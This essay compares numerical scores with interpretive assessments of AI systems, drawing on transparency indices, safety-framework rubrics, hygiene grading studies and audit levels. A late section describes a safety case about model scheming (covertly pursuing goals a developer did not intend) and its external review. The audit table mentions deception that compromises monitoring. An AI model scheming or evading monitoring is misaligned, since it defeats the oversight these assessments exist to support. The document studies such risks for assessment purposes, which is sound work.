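Chang herself thinks that things like A and B can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Suppose the vendor makes A worse in small steps, keeping the data a little longer each time, until it is plainly worse than B. Chang holds that such a small step can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones. The worst version is comparable with B, since it is worse, so the original A must be comparable with B too. Critics have attacked this reasoning, which resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap.

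| Explanation | How A and B compare | What an assessor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Look for more evidence |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that A is better | Define "better" more precisely |
| Incomparability | They can't be ranked | Describe both and leave the choice to the buyer |
| Parity | They are comparable, but neither better nor equal | Group them together without calling them tied |

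On any of these explanations, an assessor would have no good reason to give A 74 points and B 73. Publishing ranges instead of single numbers, and counting one tool as better only if its whole range is higher, wouldn't solve the problem. The ranges for A and A+ would overlap, so A+ would no longer count as better than A, although it plainly is. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals can't represent things that are on a par.

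The council still has to buy something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory of choice that requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any other, so the council could buy either tool. But a series of reasonable choices could leave it worse off. Suppose it starts with A, switches to B when the contract ends, and later switches to a version of A that keeps data for 40 days. That version might be neither better nor worse than B, but it is worse than the original A. The philosopher John Broome suggests that choosing one career over another also means choosing it over inferior versions of the other. Following this advice, the council would check each new offer against the tools it has already given up.

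The small-improvement argument supports refusing to give tools with different strengths an overall ranking, and therefore a total score. It doesn't apply when one tool is better in every respect. Nor is it an objection to separate grades, like those on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's proposed label, because, as Chang points out, things may be incomparable in one respect and comparable in another. The council may be unable to say which tool is better overall but still know which one deletes data sooner.

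Raz also argues, more radically, that refusing to compare some things is part of valuing them. In his view, someone who would consider taking money to leave a spouse for a month has already given up a certain kind of relationship. An assessor might similarly say that nobody who takes discrimination seriously would offset it against faster shortlisting. Chang doubts that such cases involve incomparability, because people who refuse the trade usually think that one side matters far more. If Chang is right, the assessor has a reason to set a pass mark for fairness, a minimum that no other grade can offset.

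### What a common scale changes

Sociologists such as Wendy Espeland use the term commensuration for expressing different qualities on one scale, and they study it as a form of power. Commensuration turns differences in kind into differences in amount, and whoever designs the scale decides which differences remain visible. Before it sees a score, the council knows that recruiters hardly ever open the screen with the rejected applicants. The score replaces that fact with a 53 for human control, which an 88 for fairness can offset.

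A scale can also change what it describes. *Accounting for the social*, a study of Facebook, argues that the company's analytics help create the social world they measure, partly by presenting online social life as a set of markets. An ethics index might similarly lead vendors to treat privacy as a feature to compete on instead of a duty to applicants.

But a common scale can also help people who would otherwise go unnoticed. The impact ratio in New York's audits reduces many rejections to one figure, and a rejected applicant may need that figure to show a pattern. The objection to commensuration is therefore stronger against a total that hides a problem than against a single grade that exposes one.

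### The same property in different uses

A property that raises an AI system's score may not be equally good in every use the score covers. The freedom to overrule a hiring tool can protect applicants from its mistakes. But dispatchers in Copenhagen were free to ignore alerts from a model that recognised more cardiac arrests than they did. A higher score for human control might therefore be justified for the hiring tool but not for the dispatchers' model.

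Even an obvious ranking of values can depend on the situation. Human life matters more than a good meal, but Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day and works only 16, spending some of the remaining time on fine meals. The doctor hasn't misjudged the value of life, because balancing different values matters in how she spends her days.

A scorer could adapt the score to how a system is used. The AI Ethics Impact Group would let regulators require higher ratings for riskier systems. This works when a risky use needs more of a quality, but not when it needs less. In that case, the scorer would have to write new indicators for each use and could no longer compare a hiring tool with a medical one, though this would matter little to a council that only wants to compare hiring tools.

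It is harder for a score to account for differences between organisations that use a tool for the same purpose. An employer with four recruiters can check every rejection if it receives 200 applications, but the council has the same number of recruiters for 5,000 applications and can't. A scorer could grade the tool separately for large and small employers, but would also have to consider who applies, how the employer trains its recruiters and what happens to complaints. At some point the scorer is assessing one organisation at a time, as interpretive assessors do.

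The argument from context, unlike the one from incommensurability, counts against separate grades as well as total scores. It also counts against general rankings and certificates that don't name a use. It doesn't rule out a score or a pass mark for a stated use, though it gives assessors a reason to judge more closely.

### False assurance

People may stop asking questions once they see a score or seal, and a vendor can print either in an advertisement. LaCroix and Luccioni fear that a high score on an ethics benchmark will lead people to trust a system more than they should. They consider this more harmful than an exaggerated claim about language skills, though they offer no data.

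There is some evidence that people read too much into labels. De Almeida and colleagues' label raised trust even though no test results supported it, although Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally did not raise trust.

The evidence that labels end scrutiny is much weaker. Experiments of this kind measure trust and willingness to use a system, but people can trust a vendor more and still read its documents. The PIP scandal shows that fraud can continue for years under a valid certificate, but not that surgeons would have examined the implants more closely without one. A direct test would be to give procurement officers identical files on a vendor, add a seal to half of the files at random, and count the documents the officers open and the questions they ask.

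Many buyers would not have checked much anyway. Without a seal, they would often have only the vendor's word, and a seal backed by some evidence may be better than that. An assessor can answer that buyers are more likely to believe a mistaken claim when it has an independent seal.

Refusing to give a number doesn't prevent misuse either. The hiring vendor could quote the interpretive assessors' finding that people control the tool's shortlisting, and leave out that they largely don't control its rejections. An assessor worried about this could require vendors to publish the whole report or nothing.

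The risk of false assurance is mainly a reason to refuse to issue certificates and favourable totals. It is not a reason to withhold a failing grade, which is unlikely to reassure anyone. Separate grades are somewhat safer than a total if vendors have to show all of them, because buyers can then see the 53 as well as the 88.

### Cooperation

Assessors often need information that only the organisation has, and it may share less if the information could lower its rank. Suppose the hiring vendor suspects that its tool undervalues part-time work. Expert advice would benefit the vendor by 10 units, but a lower public rank would harm it by 30. The vendor will keep quiet if admitting the fault would lower its rank, but will ask for help if the admission stays confidential.

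The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the vendor fears publicity. A confidential score would not harm it, and a published report with no score could describe the fault in detail and drive away just as many customers. Ranks may still be worse for a vendor than prose, since a journalist can make a headline from "ninth of eleven" more easily than from a twenty-page report.

The evidence that avoiding rankings encourages disclosure is mixed. Copenhagen's emergency service shared trial data with Z-Inspection, and companies answer the OECD's questions. Neither scheme ranks anyone, but these organisations volunteered and might have cooperated with a ranking too. UNESCO also avoids ranking countries, but its policy isn't evidence that countries disclose more as a result.

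Companies disclosed new information for the transparency index, and more than half of those in the AI Safety Index answered its latest survey, but both indices reward disclosure itself. A company can gain points by describing its data sources, but it has less reason to admit that a safety test went badly if the result would lower its score. The New York employers who appear to have withheld unfavourable bias audits fit this pattern, although they probably feared lawsuits more than a low rank.

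None of these cases compares similar organisations with and without a ranking. An assessor could do this by promising a randomly chosen half of the vendors that it won't publish their ranks, then counting the faults each group reports. The count would need an independent check, because one group might simply have more faults.

If the cooperation argument is right, it supports refusing to publish ranks, but the assessor could still give grades in private. The assessor could also set a public pass mark, though PIP's deception shows that a company may hide a fault from a certifier when it needs the certificate to sell its product.

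## What is lost when there is no score

The council learned from the twenty-page report on the hiring tool that hardly anyone opens the screen with the rejected applicants. But it would struggle to use the report to compare the tool with its ten competitors, measure the vendor's progress or write a penalty into the contract. Interpretive assessors can make up for some of these losses, but usually only by doing extra work or reporting more figures than they might like.

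### Comparison between products

If a different team assessed each of the eleven products, the council would receive about 220 pages, and each team would have investigated whatever it thought important. One report might describe the screen for rejected applicants in detail while another never mentions rejections, and the council couldn't tell whether the second product handles them well or nobody checked. When a scorer asks the same questions about every product, the council can see which answers are missing.

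The council could avoid needing eleven reports by discarding some products on price and basic requirements, then having a single team assess the last three. But it would choose those three with less information than the scores would have given it, and might discard the best product.

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard on AI companies' safety practices, led to a short public argument about whether numbers are worth having. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw his scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were "much better than nothing" and much better than any existing substitute, and that he knew of no great way to make them less prominent while preserving their value. One of the site's designers added that without numbers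 readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that the scores help them find the interesting parts, usually where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low.

Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but thought it silly "to give a score based on guesswork". When others disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody answered him in the thread. The council could ask the same about the hiring tool's score of 53 for human control. The designer's defence doesn't depend on an answer, because scores that are used only to direct readers to the right passage just need to be roughly right relative to one another. But if a newspaper prints a percentage without the passage, readers need to know what the percentage means.

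### Change over time

If a second team visits the council a year later and writes that recruiters' attention to rejected applicants "remains limited", the council can't tell whether anything has improved. It could tell if the teams had reported that recruiters opened 3% of rejected applications in the first year and 15% in the second. Interpretive assessors can include such figures without giving a score, but both teams must count the same thing for the figures to be comparable.

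A series of scores depends on the same condition, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index did not meet it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score had risen from 37 to 58 in about six months. A year later it had fallen to 41.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
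| 2023 | 10 | The index team searched public sources | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | All the companies submitted reports | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports and the team wrote six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

In 2024, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each when the index team asked them to report. Much of that year's rise came from these disclosures, so it doesn't show that companies had become more open on their own.

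The fall is harder to interpret because Wan and colleagues made several indicators stricter, so a company could disclose the same facts and lose points. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores averaged about 22. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about six points, while the published average fell by 17. Two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, had written their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average for the other seven fell by less than two points.

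That last comparison may make the industry look more open than it is, since a company that stops reporting may have become less open in other ways too. The averages also hide large changes at individual companies. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Even so, the headline of the index team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is more definite than the averages justify.

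Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and estimated the energy used in training. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta used to disclose the type and number of its training chips, and now gives the type and the total hours of use but not the number. Meta also published no technical report for Llama 4.

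An interpretive assessor could report all of these changes without giving a score. But Wan and colleagues found them because the index had used similar questions for the same companies the year before. An assessor who gives no score can still ask the same questions each time, and the written answers have been more useful than the totals for tracking these companies.

### Public pressure

A vendor whose product ranks below a competitor's has to explain the ranking to customers. If the vendor receives only a written report, it can dismiss each criticism as peculiar to one client. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, said he hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to disclose more.

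The best-known evidence that published grades change conduct comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. The county already graded restaurants, so the cards mainly made the grades visible. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. Customers' moves to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the drop in hospital visits, which suggests that restaurants became cleaner.

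Inspectors may become more lenient when a bad grade can ruin a business, so the hospital figures were important evidence that kitchens had really improved. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used more data and found that the health effect did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards, and illness then fell similarly in other southern counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants still scored higher after the cards appeared, but it is doubtful that the cards made customers healthier.

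People can also respond to a grade more than to the facts behind it. Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* found that New York City restaurants with an A on their hygiene cards had higher customer ratings for food, decor, service and price. The letter had a larger effect than the inspection score behind it. Good managers may run better restaurants in every respect, which could explain part of the correlation, but a restaurant just short of an A has a reason to care about the letter.

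In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies, using a rating agency's decision to extend its environmental ratings to more companies. Those with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did, especially if they were in highly regulated industries or had cheap ways to improve. The study measured improvement by toxic emissions, so companies couldn't produce it just by answering the agency's questions better. By analogy, a low score might persuade the hiring vendor to move rejected applicants to the first screen, which is cheap, but not to rebuild its training data.

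Leslie doubted that the restaurant result would apply everywhere. In an article from his business school (Stanford GSB, 2005), he explained that one customer of a health maintenance organisation (an American type of health insurer) may want low costs and another the best care at any price, so a standard grade would not mean the same to both. Hiring tools have this problem too, and another that restaurants don't, because the employer chooses the tool but applicants suffer if it is bad.

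Assessors who publish no score can rely on reputation instead. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean. Grade cards still improved hygiene significantly, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

Public pressure sometimes builds without a score. When Google published its technical documents for Gemini 2.5 late, British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. A finding that nobody reads the rejected applications might attract similar attention, but most findings in an interpretive assessment are less striking and harder to summarize in one sentence.

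The transparency index shows both the strength and the limits of public scoring. By 2025, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model weights, and some did so because of the index. Wang and colleagues had found less documentation on this subject than on any other. But only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached agreed to submit a report, half as many as the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it wasn't an AI developer.

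### Consistency between assessors

Two teams could watch the same recruiters and disagree, one writing that rejections are largely outside human control and the other that the checks are adequate for a first screening. If a rule sets the grade by the share of rejected applications that recruiters open, teams that agree on the count will give the same grade. Aegisdottir (2006) describes the same advantage in psychology, where a formula's result is easier to reproduce than a clinician's impression.

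Most scores still require some judgement. The transparency index's two scorers agreed on about 85% of their decisions in 2023 and 2024, and slightly more in 2025. These figures at least let readers see how consistent the scorers were, and the Z-Inspection papers contain nothing comparable.

Formulas have also often been more accurate than experts. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions, made by a formula or table, were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical predictions, which a person makes by weighing the information in their head. The mechanical predictions were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

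The formula can be very simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared predictions by experts and students with those of formulas whose weights were not fitted to the outcomes. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

| What was predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
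| Psychiatric patients' diagnosis (neurosis or psychosis) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The random weights always had the right sign, so a better test result never lowered a prediction. The last row is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks, because Dawes could use the admissions committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students.

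Dawes explains the pattern by arguing that experts are good at deciding what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one of his examples, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. A panel assessing the hiring tool might likewise notice the right things and still reach a poor overall verdict.

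Equal weights work well because, in many cases, the exact weights hardly matter. Suppose two components have the same variance and a correlation of r with each other. One scorer counts the first component twice and another counts the second twice. The correlation between their totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If the two components are uncorrelated (r = 0), the correlation between the two scorers' totals is 0.8, so the scorers will rank most products similarly. That correlation falls to 0.5 if r is −0.5, and to zero if r is −0.8. The weights therefore matter most when products that do well on one quality tend to do badly on the other, as firms X and Y did on fairness and human control.

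Outcomes such as grades, diagnoses and survival let researchers find out whether formulas or people predicted better. No later event shows whether a hiring tool deserved to be called fair, so nobody can test whether a formula or a panel judged it more accurately. The formula would still be more consistent, but it could make the same mistake every time. Some narrower questions do have outcomes, such as whether a vendor will fix a reported fault within a year. For those questions, the studies give assessors good reason to try a formula.

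Dawes argues that a formula can help even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which indicators matter and in which direction. This is often less clear in ethics. For example, the freedom to overrule software can help in one use and do harm in another.

His example of a dispute about values comes from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what the bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate each type for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight these three criteria, so the researchers suggested weighting them equally. The city council and the other parties accepted the resulting choice.

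The chosen bullet was better than the existing one in all three respects, so nobody needed weights to prefer it. But eight bullets offered different compromises between stopping power and harm, and the choice among them depended on the weights. The parties' agreement shows that they accepted the procedure, but it doesn't show that equal weights were morally right.

Interpretive assessors also find new information. These comparisons don't measure that, because the person and the formula were given the same information. The assessors who sat with recruiters discovered the second screen, which a formula could not have taken into account until someone noticed it.

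### Grounds for appeal

If the vendor thinks its score of 53 for human control is wrong, it can ask which indicator lowered the score and send the missing evidence. A sentence such as "people largely do not control rejections" is harder to challenge. The vendor can dispute the facts behind it, but can't show that the assessors misapplied their own standard if they never stated how much control would be enough.

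The council also needs to defend its choice against losing bidders. Under the EU's Directive 2014/24, public buyers must generally publish the relative weight of each criterion in advance, or the order of importance if weighting isn't possible. A losing bidder can then check whether the buyer followed its own rules. If the assessors refuse to give points, a procurement officer who probably knows less about the tool may have to turn their prose into points.

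A score without reasons is also hard to appeal. Courts regularly review decisions that contain no scores, because judges give reasons that a higher court can examine. By contrast, a company that wants to contest its grade in the AI Safety Index can't see how the individual experts graded it. Interpretive assessors can make their judgements open to appeal by stating the standard they applied, listing the evidence for each finding and letting the vendor answer before publication. If they reject the vendor's answer, they have to explain why, which takes time.

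### A trigger for a law or contract

The council may want a clause that takes effect without an argument, such as one requiring the vendor to suspend the tool if women's selection rate in any quarter falls below 80% of men's. An assessor's finding that the tool "raises serious concerns about fairness" is much harder to use this way, because the vendor can dispute whether the concerns are serious enough while the tool keeps rejecting applicants.

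However, a numerical trigger can misfire. Suppose the council receives 1,250 applications a quarter, half of them from women, and the tool gives every applicant the same 10% chance of reaching the shortlist. Women's rate will fall below 80% of men's by chance in about one quarter in ten. If the council applies the clause to a whole year's 5,000 applications, false alarms become very rare, but a real fault could continue for many months before the clause takes effect.

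Contracts can also set conditions in words. Lawyers often use terms such as "material breach" and leave a judge or arbitrator to decide whether one has occurred. The council could give a named assessor the power to suspend the tool after finding in writing that nobody is effectively reviewing rejections. This would cover faults no one had thought to measure when the parties signed the contract. But the vendor would bear the risk of an unpredictable decision and might charge more for it, and the council would have to find an assessor whom both sides trust.

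## Designs that combine judgement with numbers

Contracts and published assessments can both combine a numerical trigger with an assessor's written judgement. The five designs below keep some figures but leave part of the decision to people. The invented firms X and Y are a good test of these designs because neither firm scores higher on both measures. X scores 80 for fairness and 40 for human control, and Y scores 50 and 65.

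| Design | Result for X and Y | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate grades with no total | 80 and 40 for X, 50 and 65 for Y | Each firm's strengths and weaknesses | A quick answer |
| A minimum for each quality | With a minimum of 45, X fails and Y passes | Protection against a serious weakness | Differences between the firms that pass |
| A ranking only where one firm is at least as good on every quality | No ranking | Freedom from disputes about weights | An order for firms with different strengths |
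| A range of totals over all reasonable weights | 52 to 68 for X, 54.5 to 60.5 for Y | Totals that buyers can compare | A winner, if the order depends on the weights |
| A grade with published written reasons | X gets 40 for human control, and the assessors explain why | Grounds for appeal and improvement | Speed and low cost |

### The designs applied to real companies

SaferAI's scores for 12 companies' safety frameworks are a harder test for the designs. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic and OpenAI almost the same overall score, but the two companies have different strengths.

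| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |

The council wouldn't have to defend the exact minimum of 45, because any minimum above 40 and up to 50 excludes X and admits Y. The exact figure matters more for the 12 companies. A minimum of 20% in each dimension would admit Anthropic and OpenAI, 25% would admit only OpenAI, and 30% would admit none of them. Anthropic has the highest total but would fail at 25% because of its score for risk analysis.

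Ranking one company above another only if it is at least as good in every dimension settles 33 of the 66 possible pairs. Anthropic ranks above nine of the other 11 companies, but not above OpenAI or Meta, so no company comes first. Some of these rankings could easily change, such as OpenAI's place above Meta, which depends on a single percentage point in risk analysis (28% against 27%). Adding more dimensions would usually leave fewer pairs ranked.

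To find a range of totals, let w be the weight of fairness. X's total is 40 + 40w and Y's is 65 − 15w. If the council's members agree only that w should be between 0.3 and 0.7, either firm can come first. If they also agree that fairness deserves at least half the weight, X leads at every remaining weight. Partial agreement can therefore be enough to settle the order. But a council that also requires a minimum of 45 for human control would have to reject X.

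Two firms' score ranges can overlap even when one firm scores higher at every weight, as with the tool that deleted data a day sooner, so the council should compare the firms at each weight. For the real companies, Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI as long as governance counts for more than about 19% of the total and the other three dimensions share the rest equally. Someone still has to decide which weights are reasonable. If every possible weight is allowed, one company can be ranked above another only if it is at least as good in every dimension.

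Written reasons can accompany any of these results. Stelling and colleagues support each of their 780 scores with quotations, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, totalling more than 100,000 words, or roughly 130 per score. A company can find the passage that lowered its score, such as a promise that it "may consider" a pause, and dispute the reading or rewrite the promise.

### Rubrics for safety frameworks

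A rubric lists what graders should look for and defines each grade. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. Graders consider 21 indicators, such as whether the framework contains safety margins and whether the people who carry it out have enough autonomy.

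Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They argue that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. Yet if the grades were equally spaced, its average would lie between a B and a C. They also expect some readers to average the grades in their heads. A reader who averaged the grades of X and Y would prefer X, even though nobody had published that ranking.

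One proposal for those who still want a total is to multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each multiplied by its own weight. Multiplying the scores penalises low ones, but the weights don't affect the ranking because together they scale every company's total by the same number. They would affect it if they were used as exponents, as in a weighted geometric mean.

The rubric's sample grades are for hypothetical frameworks. Stelling and colleagues later graded real ones with their own, more specific criteria, on a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%. Cohere had the lowest total, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores on individual criteria are more useful to a regulator than the median total. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median for that criterion was zero. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and no company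 scored above 10% for a process to identify new kinds of risk.

These scores also date quickly. The 34% for Anthropic describes a policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

There is little evidence on whether other graders would agree. Alaga and colleagues warn that graders may be inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores, their agreement can't show how often independent graders would agree. The Future of Life Institute's grades can't show this either, because they are confidential. The high agreement in the transparency index is a poor guide because its scorers answered yes-or-no questions.

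A Delphi study, one of the methods that Alaga and colleagues recommend, could fill this gap. Experts grade alone, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and then may change their grades. The organisers could publish how closely the experts agreed before the discussion.

### How a safety case works

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. They are the written arguments with which engineers in aviation and nuclear power connect evidence to claims. Google DeepMind published such a case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. The argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro has this form:

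1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a reviewer has to challenge a premise or its evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review by a team of six, who each worked about one day a week for three months.

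They first went through the argument step by step and listed its defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. One defeater was that the case doesn't define "severe harm". Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently, and propose a standard record for them.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples to a claim DeepMind had used to support its premise about stealth, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, whereas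 DeepMind's argument relied on how well companies prevent sabotage. Still, if an honest mistake can pass ordinary checks, a deliberate fault that looks like a mistake might pass them too.

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the original case. In one, they argue that tests of a model can't justify deployment unless someone also examines the developer's processes and organisation.

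The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, so some of the gaps they found would matter less if it was research.

### Should a safety case have a probability?

The reviewers rated the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the same claim about real use. They gave no probabilities because the necessary estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

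An executive who has to approve a model may find "weak" too vague and ask how likely the main claim is to be true. If a case has n components, all of them must hold and they are independent, the probability that the whole case holds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied this to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. With only seven components, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. If confidence in each component is 90%, confidence in the whole is 48%.

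The formula has two serious weaknesses. First, the components are rarely independent. The same team may be responsible for detecting an attack and for taking the model offline, so one strength or weakness can affect both. Second, a more thorough case can get a lower number. If the author of the 48% case writes down an assumption the case already relied on, and is 95% sure of it, the result falls to 45%. An author who had to reach a target would have a reason to leave the assumption out.

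Practitioners also have doubts about such numbers. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases and found that they preferred qualitative methods such as peer review and defeaters. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts. Graydon and Holloway, whose work Diemert and colleagues describe, provide stronger evidence. They tried to reproduce published examples of numerical methods, with little success, and found some of the results implausible.

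The probabilities in a safety case are rough, so a developer should not deploy a model simply because its case reaches 95% confidence. They can still help the developer decide which doubt to investigate next. In a hypothetical example from Barrett, Fox and colleagues, resolving one doubt raises overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving another raises it only to 20%. If both take the same effort, the developer should start with the first, even if nobody trusts the totals.

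### Levels of assurance

A grade is also easier to use if readers know how thoroughly someone checked it. Y's 65 for human control might come from the vendor's answers to a questionnaire, and X's 40 from months of observation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
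|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Negligence and selective reporting of tests | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
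| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026, and thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if substantial investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as very uncertain.

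A level describes confidence in the auditor's finding, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily misread "level 3" in an advertisement as a high grade for safety, so auditors should always publish the level together with the finding. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when its main assumptions no longer hold, such as after a major change to the model. The hiring vendor then could not use an audit of version 4 to sell a very different version 5.

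Older safety fields also use levels. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) mentions Safety Integrity Levels from 1 to 4 and explains that not every system needs the highest level of assurance. Likewise, not every decision based on an assessment needs the highest level.

### Matching the assessment to the decision

| Decision | Form of assessment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | A minimum for each essential quality, separate grades for the products that pass, and an interpretive assessment of the last two or three | Minimums shorten the list cheaply, and buyers can weigh the grades by their own priorities |
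| Regulating companies | A minimum for each requirement, with written reasons and a stated level of assurance, plus a safety case where failure could be catastrophic | Companies need predictable rules and grounds for appeal, but a fixed list of requirements can miss new dangers |
| Improving a system | An interpretive assessment or an outside review of the safety case, with no published rank | Developers need to know what is wrong and why, and may hide faults that would lower their rank |
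| Informing the public | Separate grades with short written reasons, and a ranking only where it holds for all reasonable weights | Readers have little time and different priorities, and most can't check the evidence themselves |
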